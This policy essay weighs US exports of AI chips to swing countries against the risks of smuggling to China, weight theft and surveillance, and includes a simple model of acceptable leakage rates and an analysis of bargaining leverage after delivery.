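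In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment cited an estimate that computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital cost of a data center. A $10 billion site in Brazil would therefore mean roughly $8 billion in equipment orders, much of it for American-designed chips. But Nvidia loses money on a refused sale only if nobody else buys the chips. While Nvidia can sell everything it makes, refusing to sell to Brazil changes who gets the chips and has little effect on Nvidia's research budget.

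Cloud companies can argue more convincingly that export limits cost them revenue. Some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders, and some customers need a data center nearby for fast responses. If Microsoft can't install chips in Brazil, it can't easily serve those customers from Texas, and a Chinese or local competitor could win them and keep them for years.

Supporters of selling also expect dependence on American technology to give the United States influence. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* points to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers prefer. Engineers trained on it have a reason to keep buying Nvidia chips, and each new user makes the system more attractive to others. In Nextgov's *White House official, lawmaker call for amplifying US tech policy abroad* (2025), Senator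 Ted Budd says that an American worldview will spread with American models.

The evidence supports the claim about dependence better than the one about values. Switching from CUDA to Huawei's software takes time and money, but a customer can run a Chinese model on American chips, as G42 has done. Dependence on CUDA benefits Nvidia first, and it gives Washington influence only if officials are willing to restrict an American company's sales.

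Other governments can also see the risk of dependence, which *Programmable Sovereignty* calls the "N-2 problem". In a world of N countries, only two can try to make every part of an AI system themselves, so the rest depend on them. One of its examples is the cutoff of Anthropic's models in June 2026, for which the company reportedly had ninety minutes' notice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that such countries gain more control, for example by specializing in one part of the supply chain.

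American influence may shrink each time Washington uses it, because a government that expects its supplier to exploit its dependence has a reason to sign a smaller contract. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, however, describes the period in which the United States can shape how AI spreads as short and probably getting shorter, which supporters of quick exports take as a reason to hurry.

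### The case for withholding

Nvidia no longer disputes that some of its chips are smuggled. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his written statement he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Renting is also a concern, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

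Some of the leakage may have come from American rules, a problem that refusing chips to Malaysian companies would not have fixed. Feith says that in January 2025 the Biden administration moved its restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the AI Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May, subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not tell exporters until a year later that such sales still needed a license.

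Refusing one country can also send smugglers to another. The Carnegie Endowment notes that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted the Gulf and Central Asia. This is a good argument for tracking chips and checking buyers everywhere instead of shutting out one country after another. Nvidia says it has deployed Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling, but Huang gave no figures in his statement on how much it has prevented.

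Critics also say exports use up chips that American companies need at home, but many of those companies are shorter of electricity than of chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power his company's biggest issue. The Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 study notes that connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023. It cites a forecast that the world's AI data centers will need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, twice the steady generating capacity that the US grid added between 2000 and 2023.

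A power shortage is a reason to build abroad, but not necessarily in a swing country. Canada, Norway and Australia could host some of the same data centers with less political risk. In Carnegie's financial model, a data center is worth only 3.5% more over its lifetime in the UAE than in the United States, and that estimate predates the war with Iran. A change in customer demand could easily matter more, since a 5% increase in revenue raises that value by about 8.5%.

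To run its best model in Riyadh, a company has to put a copy of the model's weights there, where people with physical access could try to steal them. Saudi agents stole sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and Winter-Levy reports the argument that such operations would be easier in Saudi Arabia. He adds that Chinese spies can work more easily in the Gulf states than in the United States.

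The Twitter case is good evidence that Saudi Arabia was willing to spy on an American technology company, but it also shows that keeping information in the United States is not enough to protect it. A developer anywhere can also copy a model through distillation, by sending it large numbers of questions and training a competing model on the answers. A company can reduce the risk by running smaller models abroad and keeping its most dangerous ones at home. Since Washington dropped its general license requirement for closed weights in November 2026, companies have mostly made that decision themselves.

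The remaining objection is that AI will help repressive governments. The Carnegie Endowment argues that such governments have historically needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and armies that may turn against them. AI could reduce their need for workers and make it cheaper to watch everyone else. Carnegie says the Gulf countries are among those that want to use AI for surveillance and social control.

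Refusing to sell chips would do little to stop basic surveillance, because facial recognition needs few advanced chips and Chinese companies already sell it in the Gulf. It would do more to limit new uses that need much more computing power, such as reading and summarizing millions of private messages a day with a language model. The surveillance objection to selling also applies much less to the elected governments of India, Brazil and Indonesia. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Washington had concentrated its promotion of AI exports on a few "wealthy dictatorships" and mostly overlooked Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

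### How much leakage is too much

A simple model can combine the most important of these arguments. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the benefits and harms involved. For each chip, let:

- B be the benefit to the United States if the chip stays with an approved buyer
- H be the harm if it leaks to China
- C be the cost if a refused buyer gets a Chinese chip instead
- p be the share of exported chips that leak
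- q be the chance that a refused buyer turns to China

On average, selling a chip is worth (1 − p)B − pH, while withholding it costs qC. Selling is better when:

(1 − p)B − pH > −qC

Rearranging gives the highest share of leaked chips at which selling still makes sense:

p < (B + qC) ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a leaked chip does ten times as much harm as a secure one does good, and losing a customer to China costs twice as much as a secure chip is worth. Then B = 1, H = 10 and C = 2. If refused buyers have a 20% chance of turning to China, the limit is:

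(1 + 0.2 × 2) ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 13%

If the chance is 80%, the limit rises to:

(1 + 0.8 × 2) ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 24%

The table shows how the limit changes with the harm of a leaked chip.

| Harm of a leaked chip (H) | Limit at q = 0.2 | Limit at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 43% |
| 10 | 13% | 24% |
| 20 | 7% | 12% |

Halving the harm done by a smuggled chip strengthens the case for selling about as much as raising the chance of a Chinese purchase from 20% to 80%. Debate in Washington focuses on whether Huawei can replace Nvidia, but this harm deserves as much attention. It could well be rising. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of computing power to get worse, which would make each additional chip more valuable to a Chinese developer.

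Actual leakage can only be estimated roughly. Of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world, a little under a fifth, or about 3.1 million, are outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000. If all of those passed through other countries, the average share leaked was:

660,000 ÷ (3,100,000 + 660,000) ≈ 18%

The low and high smuggling estimates, 290,000 and 1.6 million, give leakage rates of 9% and 34%. This range is wide enough to support either selling or withholding under the model's main assumptions. Leakage also varies widely between buyers. Japan and Germany probably leak very few chips, so the rate elsewhere must be higher than the average. Within Malaysia, a data center run by Microsoft is likely to be well below the limit, while an unknown reseller with no building of its own could be far above it.

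The right value for q depends on how many buyers Washington refuses at once. Huawei could supply one small government that wanted 2,000 chips, so 80% might be realistic for that buyer. If Washington refused every swing country, Huawei would soon run out of chips, and even 20% would probably be too high.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Other uses for the chip.** The model treats a withheld chip as worthless. If an American company could use it at home for a benefit of 0.5, the limit at q = 0.2 would fall from 13% to 8%.
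- **Smugglers changing routes.** If half the chips that would have leaked through Malaysia would reach China through another country anyway, refusing Malaysia prevents only half the harm. The limit at q = 0.2 then rises to 23%.
- **Remote access.** Rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones, so they need a separate estimate of harm.
- **Scale.** The first 10,000 smuggled chips might let a Chinese developer train a model it otherwise could not, while another 10,000 might matter less.
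- **The buyer's interests.** A hospital in Jakarta benefits from its AI server whether or not the United States does.

The model also treats p as fixed, although officials can lower it by attaching conditions to a sale. With these values, each percentage point of leakage lowers the expected value of each chip sold by 0.11. Conditions that cut leakage from 18% to 9% would raise that value by 0.99, almost the whole benefit of a chip that stays with its buyer. Bargaining is therefore attractive if the buyer keeps its promises once it has the chips.

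### Leverage after delivery

Washington can refuse a license before the chips are delivered. Once the buyer has working chips, Washington's influence depends on what the buyer will need next.

Spare parts come first, because some chips, cables and power supplies will fail. A company that loses its American suppliers can take parts from some servers to repair others, so its capacity declines gradually.

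Upgrades matter more to an ambitious buyer. If world computing capacity kept growing at its recent pace, a country that stopped adding chips would have 9% of its original share after two years, even if every chip kept working.

**Software** also gives American companies a continuing role. Nvidia updates the programs that run its chips, and developers improve their models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that any AI system in a local data center will fall behind without updates from its provider. But the old version still works, and a government that only needs to translate documents could keep using it for years.

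Officials can deny future licenses to a buyer that breaks its promises, but this threat weakens as the buyer receives the chips it ordered. Suppose a company has ordered 100,000 chips in four equal deliveries, and officials have a 30% chance of catching it if it breaks the terms. After the first delivery, cheating puts the remaining 75,000 chips at risk, for an expected loss of 22,500. After the third, the expected loss is 7,500 chips. After the fourth, it is zero unless the company also wants to buy the next generation of chips.

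Officials can protect a deal by spreading out deliveries and asking for the most important concessions early. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before it received large numbers of American chips, and reinstalling that equipment would be slow, expensive and visible. A promise not to use AI for unlawful surveillance is much harder to enforce, because a government can break it in secret after the last delivery.

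Some conditions are easier to check than others. Winter-Levy describes a proposal by the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe to use chip exports to spread AI safety and security rules. Countries might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft, check data center customers' identities and keep registries of advanced chips. An inspector can compare a registry with the machines in a building, but has no similar way to check whether a country has really distanced itself from China, which Washington might also ask for.

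Delivery also gives the host country leverage, especially when an American company owns the data center. The host can tax the site, inspect it and require the company to work with local partners. The Carnegie Endowment compares this potential leverage to that of oil exporters. It argues that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power would give a country or group of countries real influence if it could credibly threaten to shut that capacity down.

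Winter-Levy notes that supporters of control fear outright seizure and cite Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal in 1956. But a canal stays useful for generations, while an AI chip is out of date within a few years. Seizure would make more sense if officials thought a major breakthrough was only months away, the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Withdrawing access to models is much easier than withdrawing chips, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

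Bargaining has drawbacks even when the conditions work. The government has too few staff to negotiate so many deals, and the Carnegie Endowment worried in May 2025 that officials would ask for the wrong things, such as larger purchases of American soybeans in return for advanced chips. If officials overestimate how much a country wants the chips, they may get no deal. Delays can also help China. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing had cited the long wait for G42's licenses as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable.

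Officials also have to be willing to carry out their threats, which becomes harder as American companies invest more in the host country. When G42 needed a license for each purchase, the Commerce Department could pressure it by leaving an application unanswered. Now that G42 can buy without one, the department would have to take that right away from a company whose tenants and suppliers include some of the largest businesses in America.
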